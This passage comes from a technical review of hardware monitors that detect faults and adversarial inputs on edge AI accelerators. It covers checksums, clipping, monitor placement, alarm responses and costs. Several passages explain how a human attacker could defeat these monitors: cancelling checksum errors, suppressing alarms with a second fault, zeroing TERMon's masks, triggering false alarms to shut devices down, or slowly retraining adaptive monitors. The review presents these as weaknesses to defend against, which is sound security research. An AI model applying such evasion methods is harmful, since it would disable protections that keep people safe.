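where *N* is the number of columns in the product, *σ*(*A*) is the spread of the values in the relevant row of *A*, and *σ*ₖ is the spread in row *k* of *B*. The factor *e* is the largest relative rounding difference that engineers find when they calibrate a fault-free chip.

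They tested the method with bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format with eight exponent bits, and saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per set-up. It caught every flip in the top four exponent bits and at least 96% in the fifth, but at most 20% in the lowest. On Huawei's Ascend 910B, a data-centre accelerator, the full checking system added about 12% to the running time. Gao and colleagues put the overhead of duplicate execution at more than 200%, which is surprisingly high, since a second run should add only about 100%.

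Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, found lower detection rates for the same number format on an NVIDIA T4. With the tolerance set to allow about one false alarm per million matrix multiplications, the check caught 83% of single flips in the top four exponent bits and 76% across all eight. In 600 tests, it caught no flips in the lowest three bits, each of which changes a number by about 3% at most.

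The direction of the flips may explain the difference. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number much larger, while changing it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller, so the error can't exceed the original number. Gao and colleagues say they flipped bits in both directions. But one of their tests has no results for exactly the two exponent bits that would already be 1 in a typical product, so their detection rates may cover only the flips that are easiest to detect.

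Both studies simulated faults by changing bits in software, and real faults can be harder to catch. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which checksums missed the errors on 14 of 15 faulty production servers, apparently because the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding. That test used 32-bit numbers, which should make detection easier. Passing a floating-point checksum is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is free of faults. The result applies less to integer accelerators, where the check needs no tolerance for rounding.

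### Clipping extreme activations

Range restriction limits the damage from a fault without detecting it. In a method called Ranger, engineers first record the range of activations that each layer produces on ordinary data. While the network runs, any value outside the range is replaced by the nearest limit:

*y*′ = min(max(*y*, low), high)

If a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 8 and a fault turns a 3 into 5,000, clipping reduces the value to 8. The value is still wrong, but later layers can often absorb an error of that size. Clipping doesn't change a fault that turns the 3 into a 0, because 0 is within the normal range.

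Clipping corrects a value and lets the network keep running, but it doesn't raise an alarm. Nobody learns that the hardware is failing or under attack unless the chip also counts how often it clips. Clipping can also hide evidence from a monitor such as TERMon, which looks for unusually large activations, so the monitor should read each value before the chip clips it.

The pulse tests on Intel's accelerator suggest that clipping might leave some severe failures uncorrected. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the network's outputs in 22 of the severe failures. In 12 of them, some outputs hit the highest or lowest number the chip could represent, and the network gave the same answer for every image. In the other ten, the outputs stayed within their normal range but were mostly wrong, so limits on the output would not have helped. The researchers couldn't see the earlier layers, where clipping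 might have made a difference.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Most of the detection rates above are for random faults. They help estimate how well a chip will handle radiation or ageing, but an attacker can choose where and when to cause a fault.

In Kučerák and colleagues' tests, the failure rate depended heavily on where the pulse was aimed. Of 2,750 pulses aimed at random positions over the idle device, three caused a severe lasting failure, or about 0.1%. At the sensitive spot, the rate for an idle device was 18% to 29%, depending on the network. Finding such a spot takes a long search, but an attacker can do it on a device they have bought and then target the same spot on another of the same type, if the two respond alike. The researchers had only one unit, so they couldn't check this.

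An attacker can also target the check itself. Independent random faults are very unlikely to corrupt a result and disable the comparator at the same time, but an attacker may be able to cause both faults deliberately. *SYNFI* found that after a fault had changed one core's output in OpenTitan, one more fault in the comparison circuit could suppress the alarm. Wiese and colleagues simulated only one fault at a time, so their perfect result does not cover attacks that combine two faults.

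Checksums have a similar weakness, because errors can cancel. If an attacker adds 1 to the first entry in a column, subtracts 2 from the second and adds 1 to the third, the ordinary sum stays the same. So does a sum weighted by 1, 2 and 3, since 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 0. Random faults are very unlikely to produce this pattern. Causing it with pulses or lasers would also be difficult, but an attacker who can write to the accelerator's memory could do it easily. Using secret random weights would make the right pattern much harder to guess.

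Repeating a failed calculation is a good response to random faults, which rarely occur twice in a row, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the check, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A chip that silently retries after every detected fault lets the attacker keep trying without penalty.

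## Where is the monitor placed, and what happens when it raises an alarm?

Engineers have proposed putting the monitor inside the AI accelerator, beside it on the chip's bus, on the chip's power supply, or on a second piece of silicon stacked with the chip. When the monitor raises an alarm, the device can discard the answer, repeat the calculation, reload the model, hand control to a simpler system or stop. A device that always carries on gives an attacker more attempts, but if it shuts down at every alarm, an attacker can easily turn it off by triggering one.

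### Four places for a monitor

| Placement | What it can measure | What it depends on | Can an existing product get one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the accelerator | Activations in every layer, including values that never leave the accelerator | The chip's designers, its factory and the firmware that configures the monitor | No, unless the accelerator runs on an FPGA |
| On the chip's bus | Data that the processor or accelerator sends over the bus | The software that supplies the measurements, if software calculates them | Only if the chip has spare reconfigurable logic |
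| On the power supply | The chip's total current, but no individual activations | Accurate timing, a recent calibration and the answer that the device reports | Yes, if someone can reach the supply line |
| On a stacked die | Sensors and activity counters in particular parts of the chip, plus its inputs and outputs | The package's manufacturer and the sensors in the AI chip | No, because the manufacturer has to join the two during assembly |

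Rahaman and colleagues put BARE-AI's counters inside the accelerator's datapath, the circuits that carry numbers between memory and the arithmetic units. From there, the counters can read each layer's activations without changing the calculation, but monitoring makes each inference take about 10% longer.

TERMon is a bus peripheral, a circuit that the processor reads and writes like any other device on the chip. Sateesan and Dushku built it on a chip that combines an Arm processor with reconfigurable logic, so they could add it without making a new chip. As the first section noted, software on the processor calculates TERMon's eight measurements, so an intruder there could falsify them.

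*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a design for self-repairing edge devices, addresses part of this problem by labelling each reading with its source. The labels separate the processor's reports about itself from readings that reconfigurable logic and sensors collect independently, so the monitor can still use the independent readings when the processor may be compromised.

Of the four placements, only the power supply lets a customer add a monitor to a finished product without the chip maker's help. AdvScan, the power-based method by Paul and Zuzak, needs a resistor in the supply line and a converter to read it. AdvScan chooses its template based on the answer the device reports. An altered image doesn't interfere with that report, but an intruder who controls the device's software could falsify it. In AdvScan's on-chip version, the microcontroller that runs the network also runs the detector,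 so the same intruder could switch the detector off.

### The 3D Guard-Layer proposal

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, November 2025) proposes adding a second die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that monitors the AI chip and can take over from it.

The guard die can go above or below the AI chip. Manufacturers can join the two face to face, with the sides that hold the transistors touching, or face to back. Tiny vertical connections carry signals between them. For products that already have several chips side by side, Kurshan and colleagues put the guard circuits in the interposer, a slab of silicon that sits under the chips and connects them.

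The guard die would read temperature, power, electrical noise and activity in each part of the AI chip. Kurshan and colleagues expect malware or a flood of network traffic to produce unusual heat and activity. They also suggest checking which regions of the chip are busy. For example, instructions hidden in an image might cause excess activity in the region that processes images. This could work on a chip with separate circuits for each kind of input, but an ordinary accelerator uses the same multipliers for every layer, so the location of the activity would be much less informative.

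The guard die would also run shadow models, which are backup networks that process the same scene. If a shadow model's answers differ from the main network's, or the sensors suggest an attack, a failover program switches control to the shadow model. The device can do all of this without a network connection. Agreement between two models is weak evidence of safety, because an image that fools one network often fools another. In some versions of the design, the shadow models use different sensors from the main network, so a sticker that fools a camera would be less likely to fool a model that reads radar.

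The paper reports no detection experiment, so it gives no detection or false-positive rates for any attack. Kurshan and colleagues also say that the extra layer would protect the AI chip from electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches, but they present no measurements. The next section covers their estimate of the second die's cost.

A year later, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, tested part of the idea without building a stacked chip. They took 20 readings ten times a second from an NVIDIA L40S, a GPU that can draw 350 watts, as it ran six workloads: idling, training, inference, simulated cryptocurrency mining, copying data out of its memory, and Rowhammer. The average readings differed between workloads. For instance, training and Rowhammer both kept the computing units busy almost all the time, but training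 drew 349 watts and Rowhammer drew 237.

This is weak evidence that a stacked monitor could protect an edge device. The tests included no adversarial inputs, and Benda and colleagues report no detection or false-positive rates. The readings also came through driver software on the host computer, and a stacked monitor is meant to avoid relying on the host's software.

Some of the readings also don't fit the workloads. The copying program was meant to copy 1 GB repeatedly, but the recorded traffic averaged 603 KB per second. At that rate, a five-minute run would move about 0.18 GB, less than a fifth of one copy. The imitation miner used the same matrix-multiplication code as the training workload but drew only a quarter of the power, and the readings showed the GPU's computing units as idle. Either these programs weren't running as described, or the readings didn't capture what they did.

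### Holding back the answer or checking in parallel

A device can wait for the monitor's result before it uses the model's answer, or act on the answer while the monitor is still checking. Paul and Zuzak describe both options for AdvScan. Waiting adds the monitor's checking time to every answer, while acting early gives an attacker that much time before the alarm.

AdvScan's delay depends mainly on how the power trace reaches the processor that analyses it. The network alone takes 0.96 milliseconds per input. The last column below applies the transfer times to a camera that captures 30 frames per second.

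| Where the check runs | Time from input to verdict | Frames it could check |
|---|---|---|
| On the same microcontroller | 2.6 ms | All |
| On a companion board, over an SPI link | 12.6 ms | All |
| On a companion board, over an I²C link | 228 ms | About 1 in 7 |
| On a companion board, over a UART link | 871 ms | About 1 in 26 |

SPI, I²C and UART are common ways to connect small chips. Paul and Zuzak calculated the transfer times from typical link speeds rather than measuring them.

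With the slowest link and parallel checking, a car at 100 km/h would travel 24 metres before the alarm. A bigger problem is that only a limited number of frames can be checked, so a single altered frame would probably be missed. Sending a filtered, shorter version of each trace would help.

Withholding the answer prevents any harm from an attack the monitor catches, as long as the attacker can't bypass the block. When AdvScan runs on a companion board, the board sends its verdict to the device that runs the network, and that device withholds or releases the answer. This is good enough against an altered image, but an intruder who controls the device's software could ignore the verdict and release the answer. A separate circuit between the device and the brake, motor or lock would be harder to bypass.

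A monitor that needs several flags to raise an alarm can't block the first wrong answer. TERMon raises an alarm after two flags in three inferences, so a device that blocks answers only after an alarm will act on the first flagged answer. The device could instead discard each flagged answer immediately and save stronger responses for alarms.

A design can also combine the two approaches. SILK, the weight-checking design described earlier, lets the accelerator start computing before the final check but keeps the results on the chip until the check passes. A device can also require the monitor's verdict for only some actions. For example, a door camera could show a visitor's name immediately but wait for the verdict before unlocking the door.

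### Choosing a response

The mildest response to an alarm is to discard one answer. A camera that loses one frame in 30 can usually rely on the previous frame. But if an adversarial sticker stays in view or a model weight has changed, the next frame will have the same problem.

Repeating the calculation corrects an error caused by a brief computing fault, but not one caused by an adversarial image, because the network does the same arithmetic on the same numbers and gets the same wrong answer.

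Reloading the model replaces weights that have changed in memory, but the device can't run the model until the reload finishes. Reading a 25 MB model from flash at 50 MB per second takes half a second, or 15 frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second. If the attacker has also changed the file in flash, the device needs a verified backup. And if a Rowhammer program is still running, it can flip bits in the new weights too.

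If the network remains unreliable, the device can hand control to a simpler system. A drone might land using its altimeter and motion sensors, and a car might slow down and use radar to keep its distance. The backup needs its own sensors and processor, or the same attack could disable both. The alarm also has to reach the backup without passing through a processor that may be compromised. TERMon does this with a separate alarm pin connected to an external safety controller. A shadow model can do more than a simple controller, but it is harder to verify because it is another neural network.

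A factory robot can usually stop safely where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and a drone that turns off its motors will fall.

A device can start with a mild response and escalate if the problem continues. OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, has a circuit for this. Its *Alert Handler Technical Specification* describes how the circuit collects security alerts from around the chip and sends them to the processor as interrupts. If the processor doesn't deal with them, the circuit responds on its own, so an intruder can't silence an alarm just by taking over the processor.

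In OpenTitan, designers assign each alert to one of four classes. According to the *Programmer's Guide*, a class can escalate when too many alerts accumulate or when an interrupt goes unanswered for too long. Escalation has four phases, and according to *Software APIs*, the chip's designer chooses the response in each. OpenTitan isn't an AI chip, but an AI camera could use the same scheme to reload its model in one phase and disconnect its output in a later one.

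### Using false alarms as an attack

An attacker who can't make a network give a particular wrong answer may still be able to trigger its monitor. If the device stops after every alarm, triggering the monitor is enough to shut the device down.

TERMon's results suggest this could be easy. It flagged 76.2% of images with severely altered contrast. If the flags were independent, 86% of three-inference windows would contain the two flags needed for an alarm. The attacker wouldn't need the network's weights or a specially designed pattern. Smoke or a bright lamp might change the contrast enough, but Sateesan and Dushku altered their images digitally and did not test this.

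Other kinds of checks have the same weakness. SILK locks its key after 64 failed attempts, so an attacker who can keep corrupting the weights might lock the device out of its own model. In the GPUThor attack, each uncorrectable memory error similarly made the GPU unusable until someone reset it.

Whether shutting down on an alarm makes a device less secure depends on what an attacker could already do. Someone standing in front of a camera can block its view with a cloth, so a shutdown that lasts only as long as the disturbance gives the attacker little extra power. The monitor makes things worse if a few seconds of glare disable the device until a technician arrives, or if one lamp beside a road can stop every car that passes.

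Designers can reduce the risk by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Unusual activations might justify discarding an answer or slowing down. A failed integrity check on the weights is much stronger evidence and justifies reloading the model. Ordinary false alarms are another reason for caution. On a camera running at 30 frames per second, TERMon's two-of-three rule would cause a false alarm roughly every two or three minutes if flags on harmless frames were independent.

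Even a mild response needs a limit, because some attackers need many attempts. The device can count alarms over days as well as seconds, and keep the count through restarts so that an attacker can't clear it by cutting the power.

### Protecting the monitor

A glitch that disrupts the accelerator can also disrupt a monitor that shares its power supply and clock. Giving the monitor its own voltage regulator and clock source makes this less likely and lets the monitor detect that the accelerator's clock has stopped. This separation offers less protection against a laser or electromagnetic pulse aimed directly at the monitor. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that faults in hardware malware detectors can stop them from detecting malware or make them raise false alarms.

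The monitor's settings also need protection. TERMon stores a mask for each of its ten possible answers, and the circuit ignores any bit whose mask is 0. If an intruder set all 1,600 mask bits to 0, every inference would fit every pattern and the monitor would never flag anything. Sateesan and Dushku assume that nobody can alter or disable the monitor, and leave protecting the thresholds to future work.

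OpenTitan's alert handler has a lock for all its configuration registers. Once software has locked a register, no program can change it until the chip resets. During secure boot on an AI device, the boot code could verify the signature on the monitor's settings, load them and lock them in the same way before any other program runs.

Fixed settings don't suit monitors that have to adapt. AdvScan needs recalibration as the hardware ages, and Benda and colleagues propose a monitor that learns continuously from the chip's activity. An attacker who can influence that activity could change it gradually until the monitor accepts the attack as normal. Recalibrating only on known inputs and accepting only signed settings would prevent this but require more maintenance.

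A broken monitor can look the same as one that has detected nothing, so the device also has to test it. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes two safeguards for the alarm wiring. Each signal travels as a pair of opposite values, so a wire stuck at one value breaks the pattern. The alert handler also sends test requests, called pings, which each alert source must answer. A pseudo-random generator sets the timing of the pings and receives a fresh random seed at intervals, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict the next ping and restore the connection in time.

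A ping tests the wiring but not the monitor's decisions. To test those, the device could give the monitor measurements that it should flag. In TERMon, a set of values above every threshold should match none of the ten patterns. If the monitor accepted them, something would be wrong with its masks, thresholds or logic.

### Proving the result to a distant owner

The owner of a model may be far from the device that runs it. For example, a company that licenses a diagnostic model to a clinic might want evidence that nobody is feeding the model manipulated scans, but the clinic may not want to share the scans or detailed measurements that could reveal something about them. VERA (Chatterjee et al., September 2026) lets the device prove that a performance counter's reading was within its normal range without disclosing the reading.

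The device first sends a commitment, a number that fixes the reading but hides it. A common form is

*C* = *g*ᵛ × *h*ʳ

where *v* is the reading, *r* is a random number that only the device has, and *g* and *h* are public. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. The owner can't recover *v* from *C*, and the device can't later pretend that *C* contained a different reading.

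The device then has to show that *v* lies between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*. One way is to prove that neither *v* − *a* nor *b* − *v* is negative. The owner can calculate a commitment to the first difference without knowing *v*:

*C* / *g*ᵃ = *g*ᵛ⁻ᵃ × *h*ʳ

Suppose the normal range is 1.97 to 2.03 million cache misses and the reading is 2.01 million. The reading is 40,000 above the lower limit and 20,000 below the upper limit, and the device proves that each difference fits in 16 bits, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535. If the reading were 2.06 million, the second difference would be −30,000. This arithmetic represents a negative number as a very large positive one, which doesn't fit in 16 bits, so the proof would fail.

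In the basic version of VERA, the owner and the device exchange messages during the proof. In another version, the device uses a hash function to calculate the random challenge the owner would otherwise send, so it can produce the whole proof alone and send it later.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested VERA against several attacks on networks that classify handwritten digits and the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Verification added a delay of milliseconds. Generating the proofs takes more work, but the device can spread that work over a batch of inferences. Batching delays the result, so the owner may learn about a suspicious input only after the device has acted on it.

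A range proof can't show that the committed number came from the counter, so the owner still has to trust the part of the device that reads the counter and makes the commitment. That part also has to tie each commitment to a particular inference, or an intruder could reuse an old commitment from a harmless image. If no proof arrives, the owner can't tell whether the reading was abnormal or someone cut the connection.

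Other designs prove different things to a remote owner. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending attestation so that a device also reports attacks it has detected, such as Rowhammer. Ordinary attestation may report only what the device loaded at start-up. *Verifiable and confidential DNN inference on low-end edge devices* (Khalil Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes VECODI, a framework that aims to let someone verify the inference itself while keeping the model secret. Proof of a correct inference would expose altered weights or a falsified answer, but not an adversarial input, because the computation is still correct.

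## What does monitoring cost in time, chip area, power and false alarms?

Monitoring circuits are usually small, but false alarms can be frequent. One design adds less than 4% to an accelerator's estimated area, and another fits in 7% of a small FPGA. But a monitor with a false-positive rate of about 1% would flag roughly 1,100 harmless frames an hour on a camera that records 30 frames per second.

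### What the published figures include

*From Sensors to Silicon* defines a monitor's time overhead as

*η* = (*L*(monitored) − *L*₀) / *L*₀

where *L*₀ is the time for one inference without the monitor. It defines energy overhead the same way.

The published overheads for SAMURAI, the monitor with counters inside the accelerator, use a different denominator. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) reports timing overheads of 3.9% to 20.7% for 13 combinations of network and image set. Each figure is the monitor's time divided by the combined time of the network and the monitor. In the slowest case, the network took 1.40 seconds and the monitor 0.365 seconds, so the reported overhead is 0.365 / 1.765, or 20.7%. Dividing by the network's time alone gives 26.1% for that case, and a range of 4.1% to 26.1%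 across all 13, with an average of 15%.

| Monitor | Time | Extra hardware | Power or price | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sateesan and Dushku's TERMon | 2 clock cycles, about 15 ns | 3,733 lookup tables (small logic cells) and 6,121 one-bit registers | 151 mW, estimated | The decision circuit and its bus interface, without the software that calculates the eight measurements |
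| Paul and Zuzak's AdvScan, on the same chip | About 2.6 ms in all, for a 0.96 ms inference | A resistor in the supply line | No figure | Inference, recording and analysis |
| AdvScan, on a companion board | 13 to 871 ms in all, depending on the link | A resistor, a fast converter and a second microcontroller | No figure | The same steps plus data transfer, with the transfer times calculated from link speeds |
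| Rahaman and colleagues' SAMURAI | 4.1% to 26.1% extra | No figure | No figure | The time the detector takes |
| Rahaman and colleagues' BARE-AI | 9.3% to 11.9% extra, or about 6% with 20 counters | 0.08 to 0.26 mm², or 3.4% to 3.9% of the accelerator | 2.4% to 2.6% more energy | A circuit design for the monitor, compared with an estimated accelerator |
| Kurshan and colleagues' 3D Guard-Layer | No figure | A second die | 3.75% to nearly 60% of the system's cost | An estimate of manufacturing cost, without a prototype |

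### Time

TERMon's 15-nanosecond decision time excludes most of the work. The software has to read every activation in the first layer to find their average and the share that are zero. If the layer keeps the image's 32-by-32 size, its 32 channels contain 32,768 values. At one value per clock cycle, the board's 650 MHz processor would take about 50 microseconds to read them, more than 3,000 times as long as the decision. A circuit that updated the totals as the values arrived would avoid most of this delay.

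AdvScan's on-chip analysis takes about 1.65 milliseconds, which adds about 170% to the reported inference time of 0.96 milliseconds. The percentage depends heavily on the network, because the analysis always processes 5,000 readings and its time shouldn't grow with the network. It would add less than 1% to an inference that takes 300 milliseconds. Paul and Zuzak tested three networks but give only one inference time. It can't be the time for a full run of ResNet-20, their larger image network, which needs about 40 million multiplications per image. At 72 MHz, the STM32F303RC could perform at most about 140,000 multiplications in 0.96 milliseconds.

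The 2.6-millisecond figure may also be too low, because Paul and Zuzak's formula assumes that the chip records the power trace while the network runs. AdvScan is meant to record only the last layer, but the built-in converter needs about 0.97 milliseconds to take 5,000 readings, slightly longer than the whole inference. If recording starts when that layer starts, the total could approach 3.6 milliseconds.

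SAMURAI's check times look more like software's than a circuit's. Its fastest check took 34 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames on a 30-frame-per-second camera. Checking VGG-16, an image network, took 45 milliseconds on handwritten digits but 219 milliseconds on colour photographs. A fixed circuit reading the same counters should take about the same time for both.

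BARE-AI's unmonitored inference times for four networks, 0.62 to 1.27 seconds, are identical to four in the SAMURAI paper. The monitor adds 60 to 144 milliseconds per inference in these figures, although Rahaman and colleagues report elsewhere that it reaches a decision in about six clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a microsecond at 100 MHz. Collecting the statistics might account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. The 10% slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how much a finished chip would slow down.

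### Chip area and price

TERMon uses 7.02% of the lookup tables on its FPGA. Without the bus interface, the monitor needs only 2,335. *From Sensors to Silicon* recommends comparing a monitored design with the same design without monitoring, but TERMon's FPGA contains no accelerator because the network runs on the Arm processor. The monitor fits on a cheap chip, but we can't tell from the 7% how much it would add to an accelerator.

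For BARE-AI, Rahaman and colleagues designed the monitor for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process and estimated the size of the accelerator. They started from Eyeriss, a research accelerator that occupies 12.25 mm² in a 65-nanometre process, and scaled it down:

12.25 × (28 / 65)² = 2.27 mm²

They used this size for AlexNet and assumed a larger accelerator for each network that needs more arithmetic, up to 6.78 mm² for VGG-16. The monitor also grows, from 0.08 to 0.26 mm², because deeper networks need more counters. The overhead stays below 4% because the accelerator grows too, but a real chip has one size and may run several networks. If the smallest accelerator ran VGG-16, the monitor needed for that network would add about 11% to its area.

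Rahaman and colleagues argue that BARE-AI has a cost advantage over error-correcting memory, which needs more check bits to correct more flips. They give the extra storage needed to correct *t* flips as approximately

*r* = *t* × log₂(*n*) / *k*

when all the weights are protected, where *k* is the number of data bits in a block and *n* is the block's total length. For 64-bit blocks, correcting one flip takes about 11% more storage and correcting three takes about 33%. BARE-AI's circuit stays the same size however many bits an attacker flips.

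BARE-AI compares less favourably with error correction when the blocks are longer. By the same formula, correcting eight flips in a 4,096-bit block takes only about 2.5% more storage, although the chip has to read a longer block and needs a more complex decoder. Error correction also restores the original weights exactly if the number of flips is within its limit.

The 3D Guard-Layer's relative cost depends mostly on the price of the original system. Kurshan and colleagues don't show their full calculation, but their overhead estimates vary 16-fold across edge systems whose prices vary about 20-fold. This is roughly what we'd expect if the layer costs about the same in every system. For example, a $30 layer adds 3.75% to the cost of an $800 system and 60% to the cost of a $50 one. The cheapest cameras and sensors would therefore be the hardest to protect this way.

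Their estimate of the area needed for the vertical connections is also low. They calculate that 100,000 connections, each 3 micrometres wide, would take up at most 0.47% of a 150 mm² chip, but this leaves out the space between them. At the stated spacing of 10 micrometres, the whole array would cover 10 mm², or 6.7% of the chip. Circuits could use some of the space between connections, so the area lost is probably between the two figures. Only one of the four proposed arrangements needs these connections through the AI chip.

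### Power

TERMon uses an estimated 151 milliwatts, of which 47 milliwatts come from the circuit's switching. The rest is static power, most of which the FPGA would draw even without TERMon.

Running continuously at 47 milliwatts, the monitor would drain an 11 watt-hour battery, about the size of a phone's, in ten days. Its clock runs 136 million cycles each second, but a camera with 30 frames per second needs only 60 of them, so designers could save nearly all of this energy by stopping the clock between decisions. The processor that calculates the measurements would then probably use much more energy than the monitor circuit.

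Paul and Zuzak give no power figure for AdvScan's converter or companion board. Kurshan and colleagues give none for the guard die, which would run backup networks as well as sensors. On a battery-powered device, the power these parts use could be the largest burden of monitoring.

### False alarms on a camera

A camera at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour. At its measured false-positive rate of 1.03%, TERMon would flag about 1,112 harmless ones.

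If frames are independent, about 0.032% of three-frame windows would contain an alarm under TERMon's two-of-three rule, or about 34 windows an hour. Because windows overlap, two consecutive flagged frames fall together in two windows, so the 34 windows amount to about 22 separate alarms.

The stricter four-of-six rule causes one false alarm in about 9.2 million harmless inferences, which for this camera would be one every 85 hours. It needs at least four attacked frames to raise an alarm and is slightly less likely to catch harmful weight changes quickly.

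These calculations assume that frames are independent, which is reasonable for Sateesan and Dushku's test set of unrelated photographs but not for video. If a car enters a tunnel and the change in contrast triggers a flag, the next frame will probably trigger one too.

Suppose the camera still flags 1.03% of harmless frames, but the flags come in runs of 60 frames, or two seconds:

| Rule | False alarms if frames are independent | False alarms if flags come in runs of 60 |
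|---|---|---|
| Two flags in three frames | 22 an hour | About 19 an hour |
| Four flags in six frames | One in 85 hours | About 19 an hour |

Every run now triggers an alarm under either rule, so the stricter one gives no benefit. Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that choosing a rule for a real device requires testing on harmless inferences in their original order. Without such a test, the 85-hour figure is not a reliable basis for planning for a video camera.

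The other monitors could also raise frequent alarms. BARE-AI sets its threshold at

*τ* = *μ* + 2*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of its score on harmless inferences. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.3% of harmless inferences exceed the threshold, or about 2,500 an hour on this camera. In most of its tests, BARE-AI's false-positive rate was about 3% to 4%. It rose to 10–15% in tests on flips in the finer digits of floating-point weights.

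AdvScan raised no false alarms in its tests, but a camera in use would produce far more inputs than the tests included. If half of the 318,400 test inputs were harmless and independent, zero false alarms is still consistent with a rate as high as about 1.9 in 100,000, or two an hour at 30 frames a second. Even if AdvScan's p-values were accurate, its threshold of 0.00001 would produce about one false alarm an hour.

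### How many flags are real?

When attacks are rare, most flags can be false alarms, as the first section showed. If *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

*P*(attack | flag) = *d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

If one input in 100,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches every attack and has a false-positive rate of 1.03% will produce 100 correct flags and about 103,000 false ones over ten million inputs, so about one flag in 1,000 is real. If the monitor catches only 16.1% of attacks, as TERMon did with PGD images, about one flag in 6,400 is real.

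One attack in 100,000 frames is roughly one an hour, far more than most cameras are likely to face. At that rate, even a detector that catches every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for half of its flags to be real.

Alarms are more likely to be real when they signal lasting changes to the weights, because the monitor can wait for several flags before raising one. If such a change happens once a year and the four-of-six rule raises a false alarm every 85 hours, about one alarm in 100 is real. The device can check each alarm with little overhead by hashing its weights again. If the hash matches, the hashed weights are intact, but an adversarial input or computing fault could still have caused the alarm.

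False alarms are a much greater burden when a person has to review them. In a network of 1,000 cameras, one false alarm per camera every 85 hours adds up to about 12 an hour. If each takes five minutes to review, someone has to be reviewing them almost around the clock.

### Calibration and drift

Power-based monitors need the most calibration because every combination of device and model has its own power signature. AdvScan needs about 100 ordinary inputs for each possible answer, so a network with ten answers requires about 1,000 recordings. The recordings take only seconds to make, but the inputs can be harder to supply. A thousand small colour photographs take up about 3 MB uncompressed, and the STM32F303RC has only 256 KB of flash, so a device in the field would need a connection or a visit from a technician to get them.

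If the device stores the ten templates as recorded, they take up another 100 KB of the flash that also holds the network. Paul and Zuzak don't report whether a template made on one board works on another of the same type. If it doesn't, a manufacturer would have to calibrate every unit.

Temperature and ageing also change the power traces, so a calibration made on a cool workbench may not suit a camera in a hot car. Paul and Zuzak give no schedule for recalibration.

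TERMon avoids much of this work because it reads digital values. Fault-free chips that run the same model with the same arithmetic produce the same activations from the same image, whatever their temperature or age. A manufacturer could therefore set the ranges once for each version of the model and send every device the same 720 bytes of settings.

The images themselves can still drift, for instance when a lens gets scratched or winter changes the light. A small rise in the false-positive rate can greatly increase the number of alarms. If TERMon's rate rose from 1.03% to 3%, the four-of-six rule would raise a false alarm about every 75 minutes instead of every 85 hours, even if frames were independent.

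A model update changes the activations and the power traces, so a monitor that watches either one needs a new baseline. TERMon's ranges came from 50,000 ordinary inferences, which a manufacturer can run before releasing the update. Detectors trained on examples of attacks may also need new attacks made for the updated model. SAMURAI's training data took up 107 to 517 MB for each combination of network and image set, which is a lot for a small device meant to do its own training.

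A detector that worked on new models without retraining would reduce these costs. Rahaman and colleagues trained BARE-AI on one combination of network and image set and tested it on another. Its accuracy averaged 94.8%, and it missed 4.6% of attacks. If half of the test cases were harmless, its false-positive rate works out to about 5.8%, or more than 6,000 false alarms an hour on the camera.

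## Do the detection results hold against an attacker who knows the monitor?

The published detection results probably don't hold against an attacker who designs inputs to evade the monitor, but researchers have hardly tested this for monitors that read power, emissions or event counts. Most tests used standard attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor, and even those results conflict. Paul and Zuzak report a 99.984% detection rate for AdvScan, their power-based monitor. Sateesan and Dushku's TERMon, which checks eight summary numbers, caught at most 16% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

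### Why do the two results differ so much?

| | AdvScan | TERMon |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Power draw during the last layer | Eight summaries of the input, activations and output |
| Images | CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, plus spoken keywords | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Largest change allowed by FGSM and PGD | 0.01 to 0.1 of the brightness range | 0.031 of the brightness range |
| Normal baseline | About 100 inputs per class, chosen by label | 50,000 inferences, grouped by the network's answer |
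| Harmless test inputs | Number and share of ordinary mistakes not stated | 8,000 images, including ordinary mistakes |
| Decision rule | One similarity value, with a p-value threshold of 0.00001 | Eight ranges, with a total false-positive budget of 1% |

Both monitors were tested against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, so the choice of images can't explain the gap. The size of the attacks explains little of it. Seven of the ten limits on attack size in AdvScan's tests allowed larger changes than TERMon's test did, and larger changes may be easier to detect. But AdvScan missed at most seven of the 46,000 CIFAR-10 inputs on either chip, so it must have caught nearly all the smaller changes too.

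Failed attacks don't explain it either. TERMon's figures cover only images that fooled the network, and AdvScan's probably do too. In a separate test, AdvScan stopped flagging images once they no longer caused a wrong answer, so failed attacks would have shown up as misses.

A more promising explanation is that the monitors define normal inputs differently. TERMon's ranges for "dog" come from every calibration image that the network labelled a dog, including any mislabelled cats. Ranges wide enough to include those mistakes also admit many adversarial images. TERMon's network misclassifies 16% of ordinary test images, or about 1,280 of the 8,000, but the monitor flagged only about 82 images in total, so it missed more than nine in ten ordinary mistakes. AdvScan's baseline seems to come from correctly labelled examples, which would make it stricter. Its test may also have left out the ordinary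 mistakes that a strict baseline would flag.

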